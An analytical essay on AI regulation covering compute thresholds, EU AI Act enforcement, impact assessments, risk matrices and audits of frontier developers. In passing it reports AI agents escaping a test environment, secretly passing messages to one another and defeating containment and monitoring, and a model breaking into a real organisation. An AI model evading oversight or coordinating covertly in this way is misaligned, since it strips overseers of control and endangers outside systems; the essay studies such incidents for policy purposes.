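The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers know early how much compute they will use, since they have to reserve the chips before training starts, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. A compute threshold also needs no record of past disasters. Anyone who objects that present-harm tools start too late and cannot deal with unprecedented events should therefore find it one of the more attractive devices in these laws.

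A compute threshold is also easy to apply. Two honest engineers will count roughly the same number of operations in a training run, but they could argue for months about whether a model's chemistry abilities are dangerous. Because a run of 10^25 operations costs millions of dollars, the threshold does not affect students or most small firms.

The problem is that compute is an input, and as training methods improve, next year's developers will probably need less of it to get the same abilities. A company can also train a small model to imitate a large one and get much of its skill with a fraction of the compute. The EU's count includes compute used to generate artificial training data, which helps, but this is difficult to check if the large model belongs to somebody else.

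Neither threshold counts the compute a model uses after training. The Hugging Face incident, with its hundreds of copies and long reasoning times, suggests that this compute matters a lot. The training compute would have been the same if OpenAI had run only one copy for a few minutes.

Specialised models can fall outside both laws. The drug-discovery models that researchers repurposed to design chemical weapons were not general-purpose, so neither law's frontier rules would cover them even if they had needed enormous compute. One of the models in Anthropic's test incidents broke into a real organisation even though it was not at the frontier.

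An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), objects that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. It asks the EU to build the capacity to check them, including claims about compute use. The criticism is fair, but the use tiers have the same weakness. The CV vendor decides for itself what its tool is for and whether it complies, and there are many more vendors than frontier developers.

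Training compute works reasonably well for deciding which companies have to test their models, but it is a poor measure of danger. The EU AI Act comes closer to using compute only as a trigger for testing, because officials can exempt a model above the threshold or add one below it, while SB 53's threshold is final. The EU's advantage depends on the Commission finding out about dangerous models below the threshold, and the Act does not require anyone to report them.

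### Kolt's criticism and the law as adopted

Kolt found that the proposals of 2022 and 2023 neglected general-purpose systems, proliferation and the slow erosion of institutions. The final EU Act deals with general-purpose systems fairly well. A developer can no longer escape regulation by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, and the extra duties fall mainly on the models whose flaws would spread furthest.

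The improvement on proliferation is partial. Article 55 requires developers to guard their models against theft, and the Act's recitals mention chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the risks to consider. But the Act has no equivalent of an export licence, and a developer that meets its duties may publish the weights of a model with systemic risk for anyone to download. The Act also still exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, an exemption Kolt thought made little sense.

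The Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to "society as a whole", and its recitals mention democratic processes, so it could in principle apply to the erosion of institutions too. It is hard to tell whether it will, since the Commission has so far asked companies about security, testing, monitoring and copyright.

The new chapter is mostly a separate law, even though it is part of a present-harm law. It regulates models where the older part regulates systems, sorts them by a different test, and has its own duties and its own article on fines. The enforcers differ too. According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most other AI systems. The AI Office also supervises systems that a company builds on its own model, so if OpenAI sold a CV-screening tool based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI Office would be responsible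 for both the model and the tool.

The EU Act's use tiers contributed very little to its frontier rules. The new chapter did take two things from the older part, company self-assessment and regulating whoever places a product on the market, but these are also its main weaknesses for catastrophic risk. Lawmakers had a half-written bill when ChatGPT appeared, and adding a chapter to it was probably quicker than starting again. So the Act is weak evidence that risk tiers for present harms reduce catastrophic risk, even after redrafting, but better evidence that a legislature already working on present harms can respond faster to something new.

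### The frontier rules became enforceable first

The rules for CV-screening tools and other listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, delayed them to 2 December 2027 and the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Commission's proposal had tied the delay to the readiness of technical standards and of the bodies that check compliance, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Omnibus did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

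As a result, the part of the Act that lawmakers added last is in force, but the part written for the harms they first had in mind is not yet. In December 2026 the supermarket chain's vendor has none of the six duties, while OpenAI and Anthropic have been answering formal questions from the Commission for months. No company has had to follow the high-risk duties, so nobody can yet know whether they also make dangerous systems safer.

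The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. Fines can now reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). If documents and tests reveal a problem, the Commission can order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). It would normally hold a formal dialogue first, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. It can fine a company for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access.

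The first formal requests went out on 24 August, not 29 August, as Mondaq reports. The earlier date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, online by 26 August, quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The 29th was a Saturday, and Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, which is probably how the later date arose.

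Virkkunen later said that the Commission had sent questions about safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about twenty (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The Commission therefore used the same power for a present concern and a catastrophic one. In an interview that the German news agency dpa published on 9 October, she confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, along with several Chinese companies (*Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic*, 2026).

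The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan puts its evaluation unit at 36 staff, or three to four for each company that got the safety questions. The Office as a whole had about 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Lawfare cites, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement, but even so, it is hard to see how 36 people could independently test the models of ten companies that release new ones every few months. The EU's cybersecurity agency offers some help, and by September was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

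On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told the developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model. This is a serious threat to a company with European customers, but it can reduce dangers during development, such as an accident in testing, only through commercial pressure. A recall removes a model from the EU market without deleting its weights or stopping a test in California, and OpenAI had never put the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack on that market.

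On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about the incidents themselves, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports from a meeting with Virkkunen in Lisbon. (Bloomberg's sources date the approach to October.) The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had affected Europe. It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. If so, the notification duties are not giving the AI Office complete information, even from the two companies it is watching most closely.

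On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research. That would be a bold reading, and the companies would surely contest it. If the Commission won, Article 55 would apply to how a developer tests its models before release, at least where the developer already sells other models in Europe. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a fine or an order against either company.

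## Impact assessments and low-probability disasters

A risk tier determines who has duties, and often the first duty is an impact assessment. Assessments seem well suited to catastrophic risk because they can be done before anyone is harmed. But most existing ones concern the likely effects of one use on a known group of people, so they can easily omit an unlikely disaster.

### Canada's questionnaire

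Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make, or help make, decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit or a permit. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the person responsible is normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

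1. At the start of the design phase, the department answers the risk questions. Each answer carries points, up to a total of 169. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points and questions about impact up to 52. The rest cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.
2. It answers the mitigation questions, which are worth up to 77 points. If it earns at least 80% of these, the tool takes 15% off the risk score.
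3. The tool turns the result into a percentage of 169, which determines one of four impact levels.
4. The department meets the requirements for that level.
5. Shortly before launch it completes the questionnaire again, to check that the answers describe the system it actually built, and publishes the results. It must update them if the system changes.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
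|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person | A person |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's top official | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

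The requirements in the table come from the 2023 text of the directive. The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, mainly to improve transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

When new information arrives about an employment insurance claim, an officer has to recalculate the benefit, and about 300,000 of these cases come in every year. Employment and Social Development Canada trained a model to predict whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department could close the cases with no predicted change and give officers more time for the others. Staff would spot-check a random sample. A senior economic analyst filled in the impact assessment form, and the department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a score of 30 points, which put the project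 at Level I.

Of those 30 points, 18 came from the questions about data, for example because the model used personal information from several sources. The impact questions contributed only nine. The analyst had to choose what the effects on people's rights, equality, health, economic interests and environment "will likely be", and chose "little to no impact" for all five. The model was right about 90% of the time when it predicted no change. The form describes the "worst-case scenario" as a person not getting a higher benefit they were owed.

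That is the worst case for one claimant, but the worst case for the whole system would be a fault that closed tens of thousands of valid claims before anybody noticed. The analyst does not consider this in any of the answers. Such a fault would be a fairly ordinary present harm, so the form handles rare events poorly even when they are much smaller than a catastrophe.

The scoring makes this worse because an official who does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This does little damage for a familiar hazard, where most answers are known, but it makes a project using a new kind of system look safer the less the official knows about it.

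The weights are also a problem. A system that got every available point for project, decision and impact, and none for system, algorithm and data, would score 82 of 169, or 49%. That would put it at Level II, where nobody has to approve it and software may make the final decision. No real system would score exactly like this, since any system uses some data. But the example shows that a project with an enormous impact cannot reach the top levels unless it also scores points for other things, such as handling personal information.

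The directive also does not cover most of the systems that could cause a catastrophe. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits it to administrative decisions by systems that a department uses or plans to use. The directive excludes work done solely for research and experimentation, to avoid burdening researchers, and national security systems, although the government encourages departments to comply where they can. A Canadian department that built a model for finding security flaws and tested it only in a laboratory would not have to complete an impact assessment.

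Still, a project rated Level IV on the questionnaire cannot start until ministers approve it, a requirement that is rare in the laws on frontier models.

### The European assessments

The EU's data protection regulation requires a data protection impact assessment before an organisation processes personal data in a way "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation describes the processing and its purpose, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to the people concerned and sets out how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. The authority has up to eight weeks to reply, or fourteen in complex cases, and can prohibit the processing.

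A frontier developer that collects personal data for training would often have to do this assessment before training begins. But the developer has to assess only the risk from handling the data, such as the chance that the model will repeat somebody's home address.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act adds a fundamental-rights impact assessment. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use high-risk AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using the system, the organisation has to describe:

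- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- what specific harm those groups could suffer
- how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong

The deployer then notifies the national authority of the results but does not need its permission. A city council that bought the CV-screening tool described earlier would probably list job applicants as affected groups, including older people, women and disabled people. Article 27 exempts AI in critical infrastructure, the high-risk use that comes closest to catastrophe. This may be reasonable, since other laws cover infrastructure safety.

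Article 27 is among the rules for high-risk AI systems that the EU delayed, so no organisation has had to follow it yet. The closest equivalent to a trial was in the Netherlands, where government bodies applied a similar assessment to 15 of their algorithms in 2023 and 2024, according to the Centre for Digital Humanities' *Report publication*.

Assessments under all three instruments start with a defined use and then consider which identifiable people it is likely to affect. This is sensible for a benefits system, but nobody can list all the uses of a frontier model, and the victims of a chemical attack would be whoever happened to be nearby. All three instruments also use the word "likely". An event with a 1-in-1,000 chance is unlikely, so an assessor who followed the wording closely could leave it out.

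### How a risk matrix hides a disaster

One could try to fix this by making assessors consider unlikely events too. Many organisations already do so with a risk matrix, a grid on which they rate each hazard's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, then multiply the two ratings. But this method can rank hazards in the wrong order.

Suppose two hazards are scored on a risk matrix. The matrix gives a likelihood score of 1 to anything with less than a 1% chance a year, and 4 to anything with a 40% to 80% chance. It gives a severity score of 2 to losses between €1 million and €10 million, and 5 to losses above €1 billion.

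| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 50% | 0.1% |
| Loss if it happens | €2 million | €100 billion |
| Expected loss per year | €1 million | €100 million |
| Matrix score | 4 × 2 = 8 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

Hazard B's expected loss is 100 times larger than hazard A's, but A gets the higher score. A manager who worked down the list from the top would deal with A first.

The error comes from the bands. The loss from B is 50,000 times the loss from A, but B is rated 5 and A is rated 2. The top band also has no upper limit, so B would still score 5 if it cost €100 trillion. No hazard with a yearly chance below 1% can score more than 5 on this matrix. If the organisation treats scores up to 6 as acceptable, it accepts every such hazard in advance, however large the loss.

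In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox analyzed these grids mathematically and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. When severe events are rarer than mild ones, as is generally the case with accidents, a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that its rankings lead to worse decisions than chance.

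The arithmetic is easy to fix. If each extra point stands for a tenfold increase and the assessor adds the ratings instead of multiplying them, the scores rank A and B correctly. On such a scale (the base-10 logarithm of the chance plus that of the loss), A scores 6 and B scores 8, which means B's expected loss is 100 times A's. The scale must have no top or bottom band. The assessor also needs a real estimate of B's probability, whereas the matrix only needed a judgement that it was low.

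An organisation that doubts its estimates can use a simpler rule and analyse every hazard above a certain severity separately, however unlikely. American environmental law once had a similar rule.

### Worst cases in environmental law

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Much of modern impact assessment descends from it. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations on missing information. If an agency could not find out something important about a project's effects but still wanted to go ahead, it had to describe the worst case and say how likely it was.

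Courts enforced this rule. In 1983 a federal appeals court required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo in Galveston Bay before it approved a port project in Texas. Other judges made agencies analyse the possibility that herbicides they sprayed on forests caused cancer.

Agencies complained that one can always imagine something worse. The Council agreed that the rule led to endless speculation and replaced it in 1986. The new rule required an agency to state what information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the effects using generally accepted methods. It still covered catastrophic effects "even if their probability of occurrence is low", provided the analysis rested on credible scientific evidence rather than pure conjecture. The Supreme Court accepted the change in 1989.

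Even so, in 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not leave terrorist attacks out of an environmental review merely because it could not quantify the risk, although another appeals court later sided with the commission.

In 2025 the Council withdrew all its regulations under the Act, including the provision on unlikely catastrophes. President Trump had told it to propose the withdrawal, and an appeals court had questioned whether it ever had the power to issue binding regulations. The Act remains, and each agency now decides in its own procedures how to handle unlikely catastrophic effects. The Council could remove the provision without showing that it was a bad one, so lawmakers who want a similar duty for AI would do better to put it in the statute.

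The history shows that an impact assessment can include disasters that have never happened, and officials and courts made this work for several decades. But the first version of the requirement was too open-ended to last, and the second had a proviso that could let AI developers dismiss any disaster without a precedent as conjecture. Before July 2026, a developer could have dismissed an escape from a test environment this way. That would be much harder now, but only because such an escape has happened.

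Environmental law is also limited because an agency could properly study a terrible outcome and still approve the project. The Act requires the agency to consider the effects but not to reach a particular decision.

### Assessing a frontier model

Frontier developers and their critics have proposed several methods that could replace the questionnaire, and some developers use them in their published safety frameworks.

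A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer defines in advance, such as being able to give a novice serious help with making a biological weapon. If tests show that a model has reached it, the developer must add safeguards or stop. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels. A model at the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

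A threshold depends on whether a model can help with an attack, which a laboratory can at least test. Nobody can estimate well how likely an attack is, and a threshold doesn't require that estimate. The group of victims and the intended use no longer matter either. This solves much of the problem with the older assessments, but it leaves out probability, and a developer still has to decide how much danger justifies the cost of the safeguards.

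A developer must also run the test to find out whether the model has crossed the threshold. In the Hugging Face incident, the attack happened during a test of hacking ability, so safeguards triggered by a bad result would have come too late. A developer would need to set safeguards before the test, based on what it expects the model to be able to do. Under OpenAI's framework, this could happen only if the company judged the prototype dangerous beforehand.

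Scenario modelling brings some estimates of probability back into the assessment. The assessor breaks a disaster into steps and estimates the probability of each, as nuclear engineers have done for reactor accidents since the 1970s. Suppose that ten groups a year want to carry out a chemical attack. Each has a 1% chance of finding a workable design, a 10% chance of making the agent if it does, and a 10% chance of then releasing it effectively. The expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years. If an AI model raises each group's chance of finding a design to 10%, the expected rate rises to one every hundred years.

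All of these numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. But the conclusion that the model makes an attack ten times more likely depends only on the step that the model changes. It would still hold if the assessor were badly wrong about the number of groups or the difficulty of manufacture. A developer can also partly measure the model's effect on that step by comparing people who have its help with people who do not. So scenario modelling is better at estimating how much a model increases a risk than how large the risk is.

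In a safety case, the developer has to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made operators submit a safety case for each installation and get the regulator to accept it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several arguments an AI developer might use. The developer could show that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the model would behave well despite being able to do harm.

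A safety case moves the burden of proof to the developer. An unknown answer lowers the score on Canada's questionnaire, but in a safety case it leaves a gap in the argument that the developer has to fill. For its July test, OpenAI would have had to defend the claim that its agents could not work together or reach outside systems. The agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, so an honest attempt to support this claim with evidence might have revealed the problem. It might also have missed the problem if nobody had thought of agents communicating through the test environment, since a safety case covers only the hazards its writers think of.

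The last method is to estimate the probability directly. Insurers do this for hurricanes and earthquakes by simulating thousands of possible years, and EU law requires them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Insurers have long records of past storms to check their models against, but for AI disasters an assessor would have to rely mostly on expert opinion.

Canada's questionnaire could in principle include some of these methods. AIGS Canada, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, compared the safeguards it wanted to those in nuclear power and aviation, and asked the government to add mandatory safety cases and scenario planning to the directive (*AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). The government's list of its main changes to the directive in June 2025 includes neither.

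An impact assessment adapted to catastrophic risk would keep two features of the older kind. Assessors would still complete it before the system goes into use and update it when the system changes, and higher levels would still bring stricter requirements. In this second respect, Canada's table somewhat resembles a set of capability thresholds. The questions, tests and necessary expertise would all have to change, since a department that is good at checking benefits software would lack the knowledge to assess risks involving nerve agents.

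Some older instruments give officials more power to stop a system than their frontier replacements do. Canadian ministers can refuse a Level IV system, and a European data-protection authority can prohibit processing. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires outside approval before a company trains or releases a frontier model. A legislature that added a capability test to an existing approval process would probably do more good than one that copied the new methods and left the decision to the developer. Someone outside the company would then need to audit the assessment.

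### Made-up probabilities

Critics object that any number attached to an unprecedented disaster is invented, and that an invented number is worse than none because people will treat it as a measurement. As early as 1937, the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability for some events, such as a European war. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) quotes the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who apply the same argument to pandemics, nuclear war and "our subjection to robots", and who think we can talk about such things only "in terms of stories".

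The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, make the same argument about human extinction from AI. They say governments should not base policy on estimates of its probability because nothing like it has ever happened.

The surveys give them some support. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, reports that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. This seems too strong, because in the largest survey (Grace et al., 2024), between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least that figure, depending on the wording. The median answer was 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances in general, but 10% when the question specified that humans had lost control of AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so consistent experts would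 not rate it as more likely, though different people may have answered the two questions.

Phillips-Robins replies with an argument from the economist Milton Friedman that people who refuse to put a number on a risk still act as if they had one. Someone may say that nobody can know the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway, and refuse to bet on it, but they still have to decide whether to travel. If they take the subway to work, they have treated the chance as negligible.

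The same is true of a developer. Suppose that releasing a model would earn €50 million a year and might cause a disaster costing €100 billion. If the developer counts the whole loss and releases the model, it is acting as if the yearly chance of disaster were below 0.05%. Writing down this implicit estimate lets other people challenge it. But it does not make the estimate accurate, so Friedman's argument proves less than it may seem to.

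Tokson goes further and defends the estimates themselves. He suggests splitting the risk into parts and estimating each from past events. He would estimate the chance that a superhuman AI would have the wrong goals from how often present systems behave in ways their makers did not want, and the chance that it would then wipe us out from what humans and invasive species have done to other animals. The first comparison is useful, but the second is a weak basis for an estimate because an AI system need not compete for habitat as an animal does.

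Multiplying the estimates for each step also multiplies their errors. If the estimates for five steps could each be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 243 when all the errors point the same way. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a typical error is closer to a factor of 12.

Whether this matters depends on the decision. Hazard B in the table has an expected loss of €100 million. If the estimate is 12 times too high, the true figure is about €8 million, still well above A's €1 million. B stops being the larger risk only if its yearly chance is below 1 in 100,000, a hundred times less than the estimate. An assessor can rank the two without knowing B's probability, given good reason to think it is above that threshold. If the estimate were too high by the full factor of 243, A would be the larger risk. Assessors should therefore report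 the break-even probability along with the estimate, and explain what evidence would move the estimate across it.

Tokson proposes another way to handle the problem, a rule economists call maximin, under which the policymaker picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule needs no exact probabilities, but he applies it only where the chance of catastrophe is "nontrivial", and deciding that requires an estimate of the chance. Phillips-Robins rejects precautionary rules of this kind because they often give no clear answer for extreme risks. He would have agencies calculate costs and benefits and also justify the decision in words, since a calculation that depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss can easily go wrong. He also notes that agencies that avoid numbers often ignore the risk, and that the Supreme Court has sometimes allowed them to round it down to zero.

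The critics are most clearly right about numbers that a company uses to show that its own product is safe. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The managers' figure was made up and dangerous. The engineers' figure was also mostly judgement, but it was close to the truth. The gap was a warning that anyone could have seen before the launch by asking both groups.

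## Audits: from bias testing to frontier developers

A developer that assesses its own model can fool itself, as NASA's managers did about the space shuttle, or fool others. An outside auditor should make both harder. The best-documented AI audit law is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software and has been in force since July 2023. It was the first law to require companies to commission bias audits of commercial algorithms.

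### How a bias audit works

The law applies to software that scores, ranks or sorts job applicants, but only if the employer relies heavily on it. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this as using the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or letting it overrule other evidence, including a manager's judgement.

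Such an employer may use the tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The test is simple arithmetic.

1. The auditor takes the records of applicants whom the tool has already assessed, and groups them by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.
2. For each group, the auditor works out the selection rate, which is the share of applicants whom the tool moved forward.
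3. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. The result is the group's impact ratio.

The employer then publishes the rates and ratios on its website. Suppose the supermarket chain with the CV-screening tool is hiring in New York, and 400 men and 400 women apply. The tool advances 160 of the men (40%) and 100 of the women (25%), so the women's impact ratio is 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625. That is well below four-fifths, or 0.8, and American employment regulators generally treat a ratio below that level as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage.

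Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so it does not stop the chain from using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply. One of the city's worked examples is a tool that scores people for "culture fit", with a ratio of 0.58 for white applicants.

The published figures can also make a tool look better than it is. For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, both groups have a ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and nine of them are men, women get interviews at one-ninth of the men's rate.

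Missing data causes a similar problem. In another of the city's examples, a tool advances 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.84. The calculation leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If just 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the real ratio would be below 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found both problems in employers' published audits. Most results met the four-fifths benchmark, but many of the tools could have fallen short of it once the researchers accounted for the missing people.

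### What happened in New York

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a motivated applicant might. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice telling applicants about the software.

Those are rates of 5% and 3%, but they do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may rely on it too lightly for the law to apply, or may have put the audit where the students could not find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

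The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study suggested that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A lawyer might well advise an employer with a bad result not to publish, because the city's top fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

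By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central archive. Some employers or auditors had also overwritten old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

The city's own enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller audited it for the two years to June 2025. City officials had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, and 75% never reached the right department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer, as Timko and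 Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations but refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, citing a lack of resources.

Some of these failures would be less likely with frontier developers, because there are few such companies and regulators mostly know who they are. If a law named the companies it covered, a missing audit would clearly be a violation. But a frontier developer would have stronger reasons than a supermarket to hide a bad result. The Comptroller also criticised city officials for not consulting the city's technology office. A regulator that cannot judge a table of selection rates would find an audit of a frontier model much harder to judge.

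### Why a clean test proves little about rare disasters

The statistical method of a bias audit does not carry over to catastrophic risk, because nobody can count catastrophes the way an audit counts hiring decisions. The method works on hiring software because the software makes many decisions and a biased tool goes wrong often. In the supermarket example, 800 applicants are plenty, since a gap that wide would appear by chance less than once in 100,000 tries if the tool treated men and women alike.

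An auditor can instead run a model many times and see whether it ever does something dangerous, such as giving useful help to a tester who poses as a terrorist. Suppose it never does. If *p* is the true chance of failure in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Auditors usually rule out any *p* that would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

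If a model completes 100 trials without a failure, an auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3%. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor needs about 3 million trials without a failure. Even at a one-in-a-million rate, a model that answered 100 million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day.

The trials also have to resemble real use. A tester learns little from three million polite chemistry questions about what a determined attacker could get out of a model, since the attacker will look for the one phrasing that works. The trials must be independent too, and asking the same question a million times is closer to one trial than to a million. The Hugging Face attack broke the independence assumption in a less obvious way, because a tester who studied OpenAI's agents one at a time would have learned little about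 what 700 of them would do together.

A developer can support a claim of a very low failure rate with fewer tests if it combines safeguards. Suppose a filter blocks dangerous requests and a monitor stops suspicious sessions. About 3,000 trials of each without a failure would support the claim that each fails less than once in 1,000 tries. If their failures are independent, both fail together less than once in a million tries. But an auditor would again need 3 million trials to confirm that independence by counting joint failures.

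Auditors could instead find out how the company built its two safeguards, because one bug might disable both, or a single overworked team might maintain them. OpenAI's containment and monitoring both failed in the July attack.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

Auditors of frontier developers also need to examine the organisation behind a model, because some dangers never appear in the model's behaviour. No amount of questioning a model will show whether a thief could copy its weights or whether managers act on warnings.

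In early July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents used an internal software store so heavily that they caused an outage, and the company's security staff investigated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI paused some tests, replaced the store and then approved a restart on 7 July, the day before agents set up the message board behind the attack. An auditor of the company, rather than the model, would want to know who approved the restart and what evidence they had that the agents could no longer communicate.

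*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for auditing frontier developers. Outside experts would use confidential information to check a developer's claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against standards. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction and self-harm. The list includes both present harms and catastrophic risks, so the same audit could find that a chatbot encourages self-harm and that the company has left the underlying model easy to steal.

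The plan grades audits by four "AI Assurance Levels".

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice, and the plan recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI in general.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information, so that they rely less on the company's own statements, and has them look at risks across the whole company. The plan recommends it as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
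- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

New York's rules on independence are a reasonable start for frontier audits. They exclude auditors who helped build or distribute the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer still hires the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

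Pollution control provides good evidence on this. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors chosen and paid by the factories often reported illegal emissions as legal. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut their pollution.

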